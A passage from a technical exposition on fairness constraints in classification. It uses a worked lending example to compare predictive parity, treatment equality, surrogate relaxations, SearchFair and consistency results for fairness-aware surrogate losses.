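| | Expected acceptances | Expected repayers accepted | Precision |
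|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 20 top, 20 middle | 18 + 12 = 30 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Group b | 5 top, 15 middle | 4.5 + 9 = 13.5 | 13.5/20 = 0.675 |

The mixture violates predictive parity even though both of its parts satisfy it. Group a has equal numbers of people in the top and middle bands, while group b has three times as many in the middle band as in the top, so the coin toss averages the two precisions with different weights in each group.

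This example proves that no matrix of the kind Agarwal and colleagues used in 2018 can describe predictive parity, however many rows it has. If one could, both rules would satisfy its inequalities. The mixture would satisfy them too, because its averages lie halfway between those of the two rules, yet it violates predictive parity. Mixing rules preserves a linear criterion. For example, if two rules each have equal true-positive rates across groups, so does any mixture of them.

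Calibration, a related criterion, requires that among the people in a group who receive score s, a share s are truly positive. The lender's repayment probabilities are calibrated in both groups by construction. Agarwal and colleagues exclude calibration along with predictive parity, because both condition on the prediction.

Whether calibration fits the common form depends on how one writes the condition. The required share s is known in advance, so an analyst can remove the fraction by requiring the number of truly positive people with score s to equal s times the number of people with that score. If the model assigns scores from a short list, this equation is linear in the probability of giving each person each score. Choosing at random between two calibrated models therefore also produces calibrated scores. Predictive parity is harder to write this way because it requires the same precision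 in every group without fixing its value.

### One interval at a time

Suppose the lender fixes a minimum precision of 0.70 for each group, so that repayers must make up at least 70% of the people accepted. Equivalently, each accepted repayer counts +0.30, each accepted defaulter counts −0.70, and each group's total must not be negative. Under the original rule, group a passes with 60 × 0.30 − 20 × 0.70 = 4, and group b fails with 27 × 0.30 − 13 × 0.70 = −1. Both sums run over fixed sets of people, so fixing the minimum makes the constraint linear.

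Celis and colleagues use this idea to handle every linear-fractional criterion. They allow slack as a ratio, requiring the lowest group's rate to be at least τ times the highest. Their algorithm covers the range of possible rates with ⌈τ/ε⌉ intervals, the i-th running from (i − 1)ε to iε/τ. For each interval, it finds the most accurate classifier that keeps every group's rate inside, then returns the most accurate of these. If the population is known, the result makes no more errors than the best classifier that fully meets the ratio requirement, and its lowest rate is at most ε below τ times the highest.

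With τ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the lender solves 20 problems, and the interval from 0.70 to 0.75 gives the fewest expected errors, 51. The lender treats group a as before and turns down 10 of group b's 30 middle-band applicants at random, which gives precisions of 0.75 for a and 0.70 for b. Exact predictive parity, where both groups' approved loans are equally likely to be repaid, gives 53 expected errors. The lender then turns down 20 of the 30, and group b's selection rate falls from 0.40 to 0.20, so half of the people in b who used to get a loan no longer do.

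Randomising between two rules in the same interval preserves the criterion, but randomising between rules in different intervals can violate it. Randomisation is also necessary here, because no rule that treats everyone in a band of group b alike has a precision between 0.70 and 0.75. The paper's theorem states that a threshold rule without randomisation is always optimal, but the proof does not account for ties.

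The number of problems grows quickly with the number of criteria. At ε = 0.01, one criterion takes about 100 problems, two take about 10,000 and three about a million. Each problem takes fairly little computation, because the algorithm estimates the probabilities of repayment and group membership once and then only searches for multipliers, as in Menon and Williamson's method.

With real data, those estimates weaken the guarantee by allowing an additional shortfall of κ, which is twice the largest error in any group's estimated rate under any possible classifier. Keeping κ small is hard for precision, because the possible classifiers include ones that accept only one rare type of applicant. The precision of such a classifier is that type's repayment probability, so if the model gets one type's probability wrong by 0.1, κ is at least 0.2.

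### How hard these criteria are to enforce

Celis and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Adult income data, with gender as the protected attribute. They constrained the selection rate, the false-discovery rate (1 minus precision), or both. Each ratio in the table is the lower of the two groups' rates divided by the higher.

| Constraint | Accuracy | Selection ratio | False-discovery ratio | Precision ratio |
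|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Selection rate | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| False-discovery rate | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

The false-discovery constraint did not reduce accuracy, but it had almost no effect because the unconstrained classifier already had a false-discovery ratio of 0.84. Constraining the selection rate made that ratio much worse. With both constraints, accuracy dropped to 0.44.

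That drop is more likely due to the algorithm's simple probability model, Gaussian naive Bayes, than to the difficulty of meeting several criteria at once, which is the explanation Celis and colleagues give. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in Adult earn more than $50,000. A rule that gives a positive label to a random 1% of people would be about 75% accurate, with a selection ratio of 1 and a false-discovery ratio of 0.69/0.89, or 0.78. This random rule does better than the combined classifier on all three measures, so the criteria alone can't explain an accuracy of 0.44.

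The last column shows that ratios can mislead. Equal precision and equal false-discovery rates are the same criterion, but the ratio between groups can be 70% on one measure and 34% on the other. The lender's original rule would pass a four-fifths test on precision (0.675/0.75 = 0.90) and fail it on false discovery (0.25/0.325 = 0.77).

*FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) fixes a single common value and updates it during training, instead of solving many problems. It adds a penalty for unfairness to a neural network's loss and computes each group's rate from predicted probabilities, a surrogate relaxation. One type of penalty measures how far each group's rate is from the overall rate. Another sets the common value to the current model's overall rate and measures how much the predictions would have to change to become fair.

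That value need not be a good one. The lender's overall precision is 87/120, or 0.725. To bring both groups to 0.725, the lender would accept about 4 people from group a's bottom band and turn down 16 from group b's middle band. This would result in 54.5 expected errors, compared with 53 at the best common value. Updating the value may lead to a better one, but Buyl and colleagues have no proof that training converges.

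The experiments tested two types of penalty, one on rates and one on changed predictions, on four datasets with ten random seeds each. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, both types reduced unfairness with little loss of predictive quality. For predictive parity, no method worked well. The penalty on rates never made the violation worse, but the penalty on changed predictions usually worsened both the violation and the predictions. Overfitting was part of the problem, since the penalty on rates reduced unfairness more consistently on the training data than on the test data. Precision is especially prone to overfitting because its denominator can shrink as the model changes.

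### Is treatment equality linear?

Treatment equality requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in every group. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) proposed the criterion in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* and interpreted the ratio as the relative cost that a rule places on the two mistakes. The lender's original rule has 4 false negatives and 20 false positives in group a, a ratio of 0.20, and 12 false negatives and 13 false positives in group b, a ratio of 0.92.

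Agarwal and colleagues list treatment equality among the criteria that fit their matrix form, but Buyl and colleagues classify it as linear-fractional. The mixing test can be used to determine which classification is correct.

Accepting everyone satisfies treatment equality, because the ratio of false negatives to false positives is then 0 in both groups. So does accepting as many people in each group as would repay, which makes false negatives and false positives equally common. The lender does this by accepting everyone in both top bands, 24 people from group a's middle band and 29 from group b's.

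| Rule | Group a: false negatives, false positives | Ratio | Group b: false negatives, false positives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 0, 36 | 0 | 0, 61 | 0 |
| Accept 64 and 39 people | 13.6, 13.6 | 1 | 12.6, 12.6 | 1 |
| Even mixture | 6.8, 24.8 | 0.27 | 6.3, 36.8 | 0.17 |

The mixture violates treatment equality, so the criterion is not linear and the remark by Agarwal and colleagues is wrong. The mistake may be easy to make because the numbers of false negatives and false positives are each linear, although their ratio is not. As with precision, fixing the ratio in advance solves the problem. In Buyl and colleagues' experiments, treatment equality was about as hard to enforce as predictive parity.

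### Parity of a whole score distribution

Many lenders use a score without committing to one threshold. A score satisfies demographic parity if its whole distribution is the same in every group. *Fair Regression* writes this as one condition for each threshold z: the share of a group that scores at least z must equal the overall share. Each condition is an ordinary selection-rate constraint and fits the common form, but the criterion requires infinitely many of them.

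The method therefore restricts scores to a grid. With 100 thresholds and two groups, it has 400 inequalities. It treats the threshold z as an extra input to a classifier that outputs whether a person's score is at least z, then applies the 2018 reduction. Rounding to a grid of N points changes the loss by at most 1/N. The method also permits slack, a chosen maximum difference between a group's distribution and the overall one at any threshold.

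Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, point out that the grid adds approximation error and another setting to tune. They prove that an attribute-aware model doesn't need the grid. The best fair score depends only on a person's rank within their own group. For squared loss, the score at each rank is the average of the two groups' original scores at that rank, weighted by group size.

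Their theorem assumes scores without ties, but the lender can apply the formula by ranking people within a band at random.

| Rank within group, from the bottom | Original score in a | Original score in b | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Next 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Next 30% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At a threshold of 1/2, the lender accepts the top 40% of each group, which is the top band in a and the top and middle bands in b. Demographic parity produced the same rule before, with 57 errors, but the fair score also keeps selection rates equal at every other threshold.

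*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to attribute-blind models and to partial fairness. The relaxation is a form of slack that replaces exact equality with a penalty on the difference between the distributions. The choice of penalty determines whose scores change and by how much. A penalty on squared distance moves nearly everyone's score a little, while a penalty on the share of people who receive different scores brings some people into full parity and leaves the rest as they were. Two models with similar average unfairness can therefore affect different people.

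### Very many overlapping groups

A rule can satisfy parity for each attribute and still exclude a subgroup. Suppose groups a and b have the same number of applicants, half of each group are women, and the lender accepts all the men in group a and all the women in group b. The selection rate is 0.5 in both groups and for both sexes, but women in group a and men in group b never get a loan.

Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in a 2018 paper. They proposed imposing the criterion on every subgroup that the attributes can describe. Each constraint is still linear, but ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 subgroups if each attribute can be "yes", "no" or "either" and the whole population is excluded. The reduction would need a multiplier for each side of each constraint.

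Kearns and colleagues searched for violated subgroups instead of listing every subgroup. In their algorithm, one player trains a classifier and the other looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, which then receives more weight. This search is a learning problem that they proved is hard in the worst case, so in practice they used a heuristic. If the heuristic misses a badly treated subgroup, the algorithm can stop too early.

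Small subgroups create a statistical problem that no algorithm can remove. A sample of 20,000 people has on average fewer than 20 in each of the 1,024 finest subgroups. Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply each violation by the subgroup's share of the population. This weighting makes the guarantee provable from a sample of reasonable size, but it gives small subgroups little protection, since a gap of 0.40 for 1% of the population counts as only 0.004.

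### Risk measures across groups

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, took another route to attributes with many or continuous values, such as age. They compute the average loss of each subgroup and minimise

mean of the group losses + λ × deviation of the group losses.

The deviation might be the standard deviation, which for two groups of equal size is half the difference between their losses. The lender's error rates of 0.24 and 0.25 have a mean of 0.245 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The paper gives the same formula for any two groups, but when one group is a tenth of the population, the factor is 0.3 rather than one half.

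At λ = 1 the objective is 0.25, the loss of the worse-off group. When λ is above 1, the lender can lower the objective by making more mistakes in group a, because the deviation falls faster than the mean rises. To rule this out, Williamson and Menon require the combined measure to be monotone, so that raising a group's loss can never lower the objective. *Superquantiles at Work* (2022) lists monotonicity, convexity, and scaling in proportion to the losses as key properties. If each person's loss is convex, a measure that is both monotone and convex keeps the training problem convex.

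The main example is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) describes it as the worst average loss over subgroups of a particular size. For the lender, the CVaR of the worst half of the population is 0.25, the error rate of group b. For the worst three-quarters it is 0.247, and for everyone it is the ordinary error rate of 0.245. By shrinking the subgroup, the developer can shift the focus gradually from average performance to the worst-off group.

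These measures are not linear, but they can still be written in terms of reweighting. CVaR equals the largest average loss that reweighting the groups within certain limits can produce, so training is again a game between a learner and a player who sets the weights. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) uses the same connection for more than two classes and for several losses at once.

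The method limits the choice of fairness criterion. Williamson and Menon use the same loss, usually a convex surrogate, for both accuracy and fairness, so their framework compares how well the model predicts for each group. It does not cover demographic parity, which does not depend on the true label.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues required that two people's chances of acceptance differ by no more than the distance between them, a measure of how different they are for the task at hand. This constraint is linear in those chances, so a random mixture of classifiers that satisfy it also satisfies it. Dwork and colleagues solved the resulting optimisation problem as a linear programme.

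Individual fairness departs from the common form by constraining each pair of applicants. The lender's 200 applicants make 19,900 pairs, and 10,000 applicants make about 50 million. A larger sample adds constraints without making any one of them more certain, because each concerns two people instead of an average over many. Somebody also has to specify the distance between applicants. If applicants in the same band count as identical, the lender must treat the two groups' middle bands alike. Demographic parity then requires 97 errors instead of 57, as it did for the attribute-blind lender.

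Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that the prediction for a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group and everything that group membership causes had changed accordingly. No dataset contains this hypothetical version of the person, so the analyst needs a causal model.

Two causal models can fit the lender's records equally well but differ on whether the original rule is counterfactually fair. In the first, group membership has no effect on an applicant's band, and the two are correlated only because they share a common cause. Changing an applicant's group would then leave the band unchanged, so the rule is fair. In the second, membership in b lowers people's bands but preserves their rank within the group. The 40 highest-ranked of b's 60 bottom-band applicants would then have been in the middle band as members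 of a, and the lender would have accepted them. To be fair under this model, the lender has to decide by rank within each group, which leads to the demographic-parity rule. An analyst can write the criterion as linear constraints on pairs under either model, but can't tell from the records which model is right.

### Criteria that conflict

Even criteria that an algorithm can enforce separately may be impossible to satisfy together. In the best-known result of this kind, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2017) shows that a score calibrated in each group generally cannot also be balanced. A score is balanced if the average score of truly positive people is the same in both groups, and the average score of truly negative people is also the same in both groups. Balance is the counterpart of equalized odds for scores.

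The proof takes one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its truly positive members and x the average score of its truly negative members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The lender's calibrated score averages 0.74 for repayers in group a and 0.55 for those in group b. For defaulters, it averages 0.46 in group a and 0.29 in group b.

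Chouldechova's equation gives the corresponding result for decisions. The only exceptions are rules that accept no defaulters or no repayers. Every band of the lender's applicants contains both, so the lender's only such rule is to accept nobody, which leaves precision undefined.

Berk and colleagues show the conflict with invented parole data. Their algorithm misclassifies 40% of those who fail on parole and 40% of those who succeed, among both women and men, so equalized odds holds. But half of the women succeed, compared with a third of the men, so 40% of the women predicted to fail would have succeeded, compared with 25% of the men. The ratio of false negatives (people wrongly predicted to succeed) to false positives is 1 for women and 2 for men. When they adjust the men's predictions to bring this ratio to 1, the share of predicted successes who fail also becomes equal for women and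 men, but the men's false-negative rate falls to 20% and equalized odds no longer holds.

The lender faces the same trade-offs. This table compares the most accurate rule under each criterion when rules can use group membership and randomise. A negative gap means that group b has the higher rate.

| Criterion imposed | Expected errors | Selection gap | True-positive gap | False-positive gap | Precision gap |
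|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.075 |
| Demographic parity | 57 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.10 | 0.225 |
| Equalized odds | 57 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Predictive parity | 53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 |

Imposing predictive parity widens every other gap, and imposing either of the other two criteria more than doubles the precision gap. A developer who reports only the imposed criterion would miss these increases.

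Some pairs of criteria can be satisfied together, but doing so increases errors. The lender can satisfy demographic parity and predictive parity by giving group a the same mix of loans as group b, with 10 going to applicants in the top band and 30 to applicants in the middle band. It then turns down 30 of the 40 safest applicants in group a and makes 75 errors.

A coin toss satisfies every parity criterion in the linear class, so these criteria never contradict each other. If the lender accepts each applicant with probability 1/2, both groups have selection, true-positive, false-positive and error rates of 0.5. For this population, any rule that exactly satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and equal error rates must have these same rates, so it makes 100 errors on 200 applicants, as many as the coin toss. An algorithm given all three constraints with no slack would therefore be correct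 to return the coin toss.

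## 2019 to 2026: when the relaxed constraint is met and the rule is still unfair

Suppose two groups have ten applicants each. In group a, nine people score +1 and one scores −9. In group b, nine score −1 and one scores +9. Both groups have a mean score of 0, so the linear gap is 0 and the linear constraint holds exactly. But a lender that accepts everyone who scores above 0 takes nine people from group a and one from group b, so the true selection-rate gap is 0.8.

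The surrogate relaxation is at fault. Donini and colleagues' correction term, Δ̂, is itself 0.8 here, so their bound on the true gap holds, but a developer can't use it to foresee the problem before training.

### Bounds from above and below

*Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives two small examples in which the surrogate gap differs from the true gap. In the first, the surrogate gap is 0 and the true gap is 0.25. In the second, the surrogate gap is 0.5 and the true gap is 0, so the constraint would exclude a fair classifier.

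Their remedy starts by rewriting the gap as

gap = share of a accepted + share of b rejected − 1.

If the developer uses the same convex surrogate to limit the gap in both directions, one of the two constraints is not convex. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the accept-or-reject step with a convex function that lies above it for the upper limit, and with a concave function that lies below it for the lower limit. With hinge functions, these are max(0, 1 + f) and min(1, f), where f is the score. Both constraints are then convex, and a standard solver can handle them.

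These functions misstate the gap, so Zhang and colleagues also work out how large the true gap can be for a given surrogate gap:

gap ≤ G + ψ⁻¹(surrogate gap − smallest possible surrogate gap).

G is the lowest signed gap that any classifier could have with the available features. The function ψ depends on the surrogate, and for the hinge it is ψ(μ) = μ. For an attribute-blind lender with band scores of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6, G is −0.40, the surrogate gap is 1.50 and its smallest possible value is 0.20. The true gap is therefore at most 0.90, and a matching calculation gives a lower bound of 0.10. The actual gap is 0.40.

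Bounds this wide can't enforce a small gap. To guarantee a gap of at most ε in each direction, the lender must keep each direction's hinge surrogate at or below ε + 0.60. Like the hinge proxies in Cotter and colleagues' game, the two surrogates add up to at least 2, so both limits can hold only if ε is 0.40 or more. But 0.40 is the largest gap that any attribute-blind rule can have in this population. By the same algebra, on any dataset, the hinge pair can guarantee a limit in both directions only if that limit is so loose that every possible classifier meets it.

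Lohaus and colleagues found this problem on a toy dataset of 600 points. With the same limit in both directions, the two constraints could not both be met at any limit up to 1.13, although no gap can exceed 1. With a limit of 0 in one direction, they could not both be met until the limit in the other direction passed 1.95.

On the Adult and Dutch census data, Zhang and colleagues' method still reached smaller gaps than two methods by Zafar and colleagues. Zhang's group varied the limits and plotted the gap each one produced. Their results show that the constraints can move a model towards parity, but not that the model stays within the requested limit.

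Zhang and colleagues also propose a check developers can run before training. If the largest gap any classifier could have is within the limit, no constraint is needed. That largest gap was 0.967 on Adult and 0.516 on the Dutch data, so the check rarely helps with real features. They reduced the gap to 0.046 on Adult only by shuffling the sex column and reducing every attribute to two values.

### Why flexible models escape the linear constraint

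Lohaus and colleagues traced the failure of the linear constraint to two causes. One is that the intercept, the constant a linear model adds to every score, drops out of the constraint, as Olfat and Aswani had noted. On the toy data, shifting a classifier that met the linear constraint changed its true gap but not its relaxed value.

The other cause is the model's flexibility. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, using a kernel that lets the decision boundary bend around individual examples. They varied the permitted linear gap and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model simple. Tightening the permitted gap reduced the true gap when regularisation was strong but had no effect when it was weak.

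Their explanation is that a flexible model can meet the constraint by changing the scores of a few people. With the hinge loss, this may not increase the loss at all, because a defaulter who scores below −1 adds nothing to it, however low the score goes. A model that can single out one such person in group a can therefore lower the group's mean score as far as necessary without changing any decision.

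The same effect appears in the lender's data without any outliers. Suppose an attribute-aware lender trains a model with logistic loss and requires the groups to have equal mean scores. A simple model has three coefficients: an intercept, one for the band number and one for the group. A flexible model can give each band in each group its own score.

| Model | Group | Top band | Middle band | Bottom band | Mean score | Selection rate |
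|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | a | 1.54 | −0.25 | −2.03 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Simple | b | 2.79 | 1.00 | −0.78 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Flexible | a | 1.45 | 0.04 | −2.10 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Flexible | b | 4.67 | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Both models meet the constraint exactly. The simple one reaches demographic parity, with 57 expected errors. The flexible one makes the same decisions as a model with no constraint, so its gap is still 0.40. It raises the score of group b's top band from 2.20 to 4.67, which helps to equalise the means, but the lender accepted the ten applicants in that band anyway.

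A later surrogate by Zafar and colleagues replaces the score f with min(0, f), so scores above zero no longer matter. Lohaus and colleagues found that this surrogate follows the true gap more closely than the linear version but is still far off for many classifiers. They also found that it makes the training problem non-convex. The surrogate also fails on the ten-person groups, where min(0, f) averages −0.9 in both.

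### Searching for the price that closes the gap

Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, keeps a convex surrogate but does not rely on its value. For a given multiplier λ, it minimises

training loss + λ × surrogate gap + β × squared size of the weights.

The surrogate gap is signed here, so a larger λ keeps pushing the model towards the other group. At λ = 0 the model has its original bias, and at λ = 1 it usually favours the group it used to disadvantage. SearchFair measures the true gap at both ends, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half of the interval in which the sign changes. Ten steps narrow λ to about a thousandth of the original range.

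The search works if the true gap changes continuously with λ, because then it must pass through zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove continuity under several conditions. The weight penalty satisfies one of them by making the objective strongly convex. Another is that almost nobody has a score exactly at the threshold.

The lender's population violates that condition because all 40 people in group a's middle band share one score. When that score crosses zero, they all lose their loans at once. Under equal opportunity, if decisions for the other bands stay the same, the gap jumps from 0.25 to −0.13, and no λ brings it to zero. SearchFair would return the rule with the gap of −0.13, which is smaller in absolute value. With a finely graded score, such jumps would be small.

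The continuity theorem applies to the true population, but the search uses the gap measured on the training data, so sampling error remains. The theorem also does not guarantee accuracy. On the Adult dataset, every method that achieved a near-zero selection-rate gap did so by giving almost everyone the same label.

### Results on six datasets

Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with five alternatives on six datasets. They set every permitted gap to zero and withheld the protected attribute at prediction time. The table shows the linear models' test results for demographic parity on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The models used 38 labelled attributes to predict whether a person was smiling, with sex as the protected attribute.

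| Method | Difference in mean scores | True gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Linear constraint, Zafar and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Linear constraint, Donini and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Two-player method, Cotter and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| SearchFair | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Same label for everyone | – | 0 | 0.48 |

The linear constraints nearly eliminated the difference in mean scores, as designed, but most of the true gap remained. The two methods that closed the true gap left a large difference in mean scores. Both count actual decisions during training, SearchFair to choose λ and the two-player method to update its multipliers.

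SearchFair came close to a zero gap on every dataset, sometimes with a slightly higher error. Only the two-player method did comparably well. On Adult and the Dutch data, the linear constraints worked reasonably well with linear models and failed with flexible ones. On CelebA, by contrast, flexible models had somewhat smaller gaps, but the gaps were still 0.17.

These results look much worse for the linear constraint than Donini and colleagues' own experiments did, partly because the two teams chose their settings differently. Lohaus and colleagues chose the most accurate settings, while Donini and colleagues chose the fairest among those with nearly the best accuracy. Lohaus and colleagues found that the linear methods also improved under the second procedure, but they object that it leaves unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. A developer who only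 cares about the finished model may not mind, but is then selecting on the true gap.

### Sharper surrogates and exact decisions

Another response is to build a surrogate that looks more like the accept-or-reject step. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses tanh(c × max(0, f)), which is 0 for rejected applicants and rises towards 1 as the score increases. A larger c makes the rise steeper. On the ten-person groups, this surrogate gives a gap of 0.59 at c = 1 and 0.80 at c = 3, so it detects the disparity that the linear surrogate misses.

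The steeper curve is harder to train with. For someone who scores 1, its slope is 0.42 at c = 1 and 0.03 at c = 3, so Padh and colleagues recommend small values of c. For rejected applicants the slope is zero at every c, which gives a gradient-based optimiser no direct signal to accept them. The surrogate is also not convex. Padh and colleagues prove that it approaches the true step as c grows, but this does not guarantee a small gap for any particular model. In their experiments on four datasets, the method lost less accuracy than the debiasing algorithms they compared it with.

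*Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) avoids surrogates in the constraint and optimises the decisions themselves, for both least-squares and logistic regression. It measures demographic parity over a grid of thresholds. For each person and threshold, a binary variable z records whether the prediction exceeds the threshold, so the constraint counts actual decisions. But the problem is NP-hard even with one threshold and no loss to minimise, so no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly.

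Solvers for such problems usually start by letting z take any value between 0 and 1. Integer programmers call this step a relaxation as well, and it has the same weakness as a loose surrogate. The standard formulation ties z to the score f, measured from the threshold, through

f ≤ Mz and f ≥ −M(1 − z),

where M is a large number. If z is 1/2 for everybody, both inequalities allow any score between −M/2 and M/2. The apparent gap is zero, and the solver can return the model it would have found without a fairness requirement. Deza and colleagues prove that no tighter convex description of the link between z and f would help.

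Deza and colleagues get a stronger version by including each person's loss in the description. A person with z = 1/2 then counts as an even mixture of two predictions, one on each side of the threshold, and the objective includes the loss of both. If the person's correct value is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and the loss is squared, the smallest loss for such a mixture is half of (0.5 − 0.9)², or 0.08, whereas the standard formulation assigns no loss. Developers can use the stronger version as a model on its own or as the starting point for an exact search on moderately sized problems. Deza and colleagues report predictive performance competitive with the best existing methods and much shorter training times.

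### When a surrogate recovers the optimal rule

Song and colleagues start from a fixed price instead of a promised gap. The target is Menon and Williamson's optimal rule for that price, which accepts an applicant when

η − c − λ(η̄ − c̄) > 0,

with η the chance of repayment and η̄ the chance of belonging to group a. Song and colleagues replace both the accuracy risk and the group risk with surrogates and ask when the minimiser still makes these decisions. They call this property fairness-aware Fisher consistency.

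The answer depends on the slopes of the loss functions at a score of zero. Let L₁ and L₀ be the accuracy surrogates for people who would repay and people who would default, and let L̄_a and L̄_b be the fairness surrogates for the two groups. For demographic parity, the conditions are

1. L₁′ < L₀′
2. L₁′ − L₀′ = L̄_a′ − L̄_b′
3. cL₁′ + (1 − c)L₀′ = λ[c̄L̄_a′ + (1 − c̄)L̄_b′]

with every slope taken at zero. To see why they work, consider an applicant whose score is currently zero. If the expected objective slopes downwards there, a higher score reduces it, and a convex objective has its minimum at a positive score. The lender then accepts the applicant. The second and third conditions make this slope a constant multiple of η − c − λ(η̄ − c̄), and the first makes the constant negative. The objective therefore slopes downwards exactly when the optimal rule accepts. Song and colleagues prove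 that the conditions are also necessary if the objective is strictly convex and some technical requirements hold.

The second condition has no counterpart in ordinary classification, but violating it may do less harm than it seems. If a developer halves a linear fairness penalty, the slopes no longer match, but the resulting rule is still optimal for a penalty weight of λ/2. The mismatch matters if the developer treats the value of λ as meaningful, and much less if they tune λ by checking the gap.

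Logistic loss with a linear penalty meets all three conditions. This is the penalised form of Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, the same kind of surrogate that failed in Lohaus and colleagues' tests. With p as group a's share of the population, c = 1/2 and c̄ = p, the expected objective for one applicant simplifies to

log(1 + e^f) − S × f, where S = η − λ(η̄ − p).

This is ordinary logistic regression with the repayment probability η replaced by S. The penalty lowers the apparent repayment probability of people who are likely to be in group a and raises it for the others. The lender accepts when S exceeds 1/2.

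S can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it is not always a valid probability. If S is above 1, a higher score always lowers the objective, so no minimum exists. The theorem therefore requires λ to stay below a limit λ_max, the value at which S first reaches 0 or 1 for some type of applicant. A few near-certain cases can make this limit tiny, so features that predict repayment better tend to leave a narrower range of usable values of λ.

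Song and colleagues also bound the harm from imperfect training. For logistic loss with the linear penalty,

excess fairness-aware risk ≤ √(½ × excess surrogate risk).

Excess risk is how far a risk is above its minimum. At λ = 0, an excess risk of 0.01 corresponds to four additional errors among the lender's 200 applicants. To guarantee that level, training has to bring the surrogate risk within 0.0002 of its minimum. For the hinge loss with a linear penalty and equal costs, the bound has no square root, so bringing the surrogate risk within 0.01 of its minimum is enough.

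### A consistent surrogate and an open gap

For the attribute-aware lender, S is η − λ/2 in group a and η + λ/2 in group b. Group b's top band has a repayment probability of 0.9, so its S reaches 1 at λ = 0.2, which is λ_max. The gap also starts to close at λ = 0.2, because S for group a's middle band falls to 1/2 there. The gap therefore stays at 0.40 for every λ that the theorem allows.

The coincidence depends on the numbers. If group b's top band repaid with probability 0.85, the limit would be 0.3, and any price between 0.2 and 0.3 would produce demographic parity. The limit also depends on the losses. Song and colleagues analyse four pairs, each in a different setting, and the same calculations for the lender's setting give these limits:

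| Accuracy loss | Fairness penalty | Limit on λ for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Linear | 0.2 |
| Logistic | Logistic | 0.1 |
| Hinge | Linear | 0.1 |
| Exponential | Linear | None |

For large scores, the logistic and hinge losses grow only linearly, so a linear penalty can outweigh them. The exponential loss grows faster than any linear function. A lender who uses it can set λ just above 0.2 and get the demographic-parity rule with its 57 expected errors.

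The same example reconciles the two sets of results. The flexible model in the earlier table met the linear constraint exactly, with a multiplier λ of about 0.181. Song and colleagues' theorem applies at that value, so the flexible model is the optimal rule for λ = 0.181. At that λ, closing the gap is not worth the extra errors, so the optimal rule leaves it at 0.40. Consistency ensures that the surrogate gives the right rule for a given λ, but the linear constraint sets λ from mean scores, which may have little to do with the λ that closes the true gap.

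The risk bound does not control the gap either. At λ = 0.19, rejecting group a's whole middle band raises the combined risk by only 0.001. A model within 0.001 of the optimum can therefore have a gap of 0.40 or zero.

Consistency also assumes that the model can give every type of applicant any score. The simple logistic regression cannot, and at λ = 0.18 it rejects group a's middle band, which the optimal rule at that λ would accept. At λ = 0.3, which is above the limit, it still has a well-defined minimum and reaches demographic parity. This departure from the theory helps the lender, because the simpler model closes the gap at values of λ where the consistent one does not. On other data, a restriction on the model could just as easily move the gap in the wrong direction.

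### The simulation and the credit data

Song and colleagues tested the logistic version on simulated data with two features. They confined the features to a square because λ_max would otherwise have been zero; within the square it was 1.18. With 20,000 examples and a target λ of 0.6, the excess risk was lowest when the cost parameters and λ matched the theory. The risk stayed small for other values of λ below 1.18 and rose steeply above that. The setup was favourable because the model received the true η and η̄, which a developer with real data has to estimate, and only had to learn how to combine them.

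Song and colleagues' real-data example is Give Me Some Credit, a set of 150,000 consumer credit records. The task was to predict serious delinquency within two years, which about 6.7% of borrowers experienced. The protected attribute was whether a borrower was under 25, the criterion was equal opportunity, and the models did not use age when predicting. An ordinary support vector machine labelled no delinquent borrower as delinquent, so they made a missed delinquency four times as costly as a false alarm. The resulting model had an equal opportunity gap of 0.127. With a linear fairness penalty at λ = 0.9, the gap fell to 0.0015 and the cost-sensitive risk barely changed, from 0.0401 to 0.0399. Raising λ to 2 increased the gap to 0.489.

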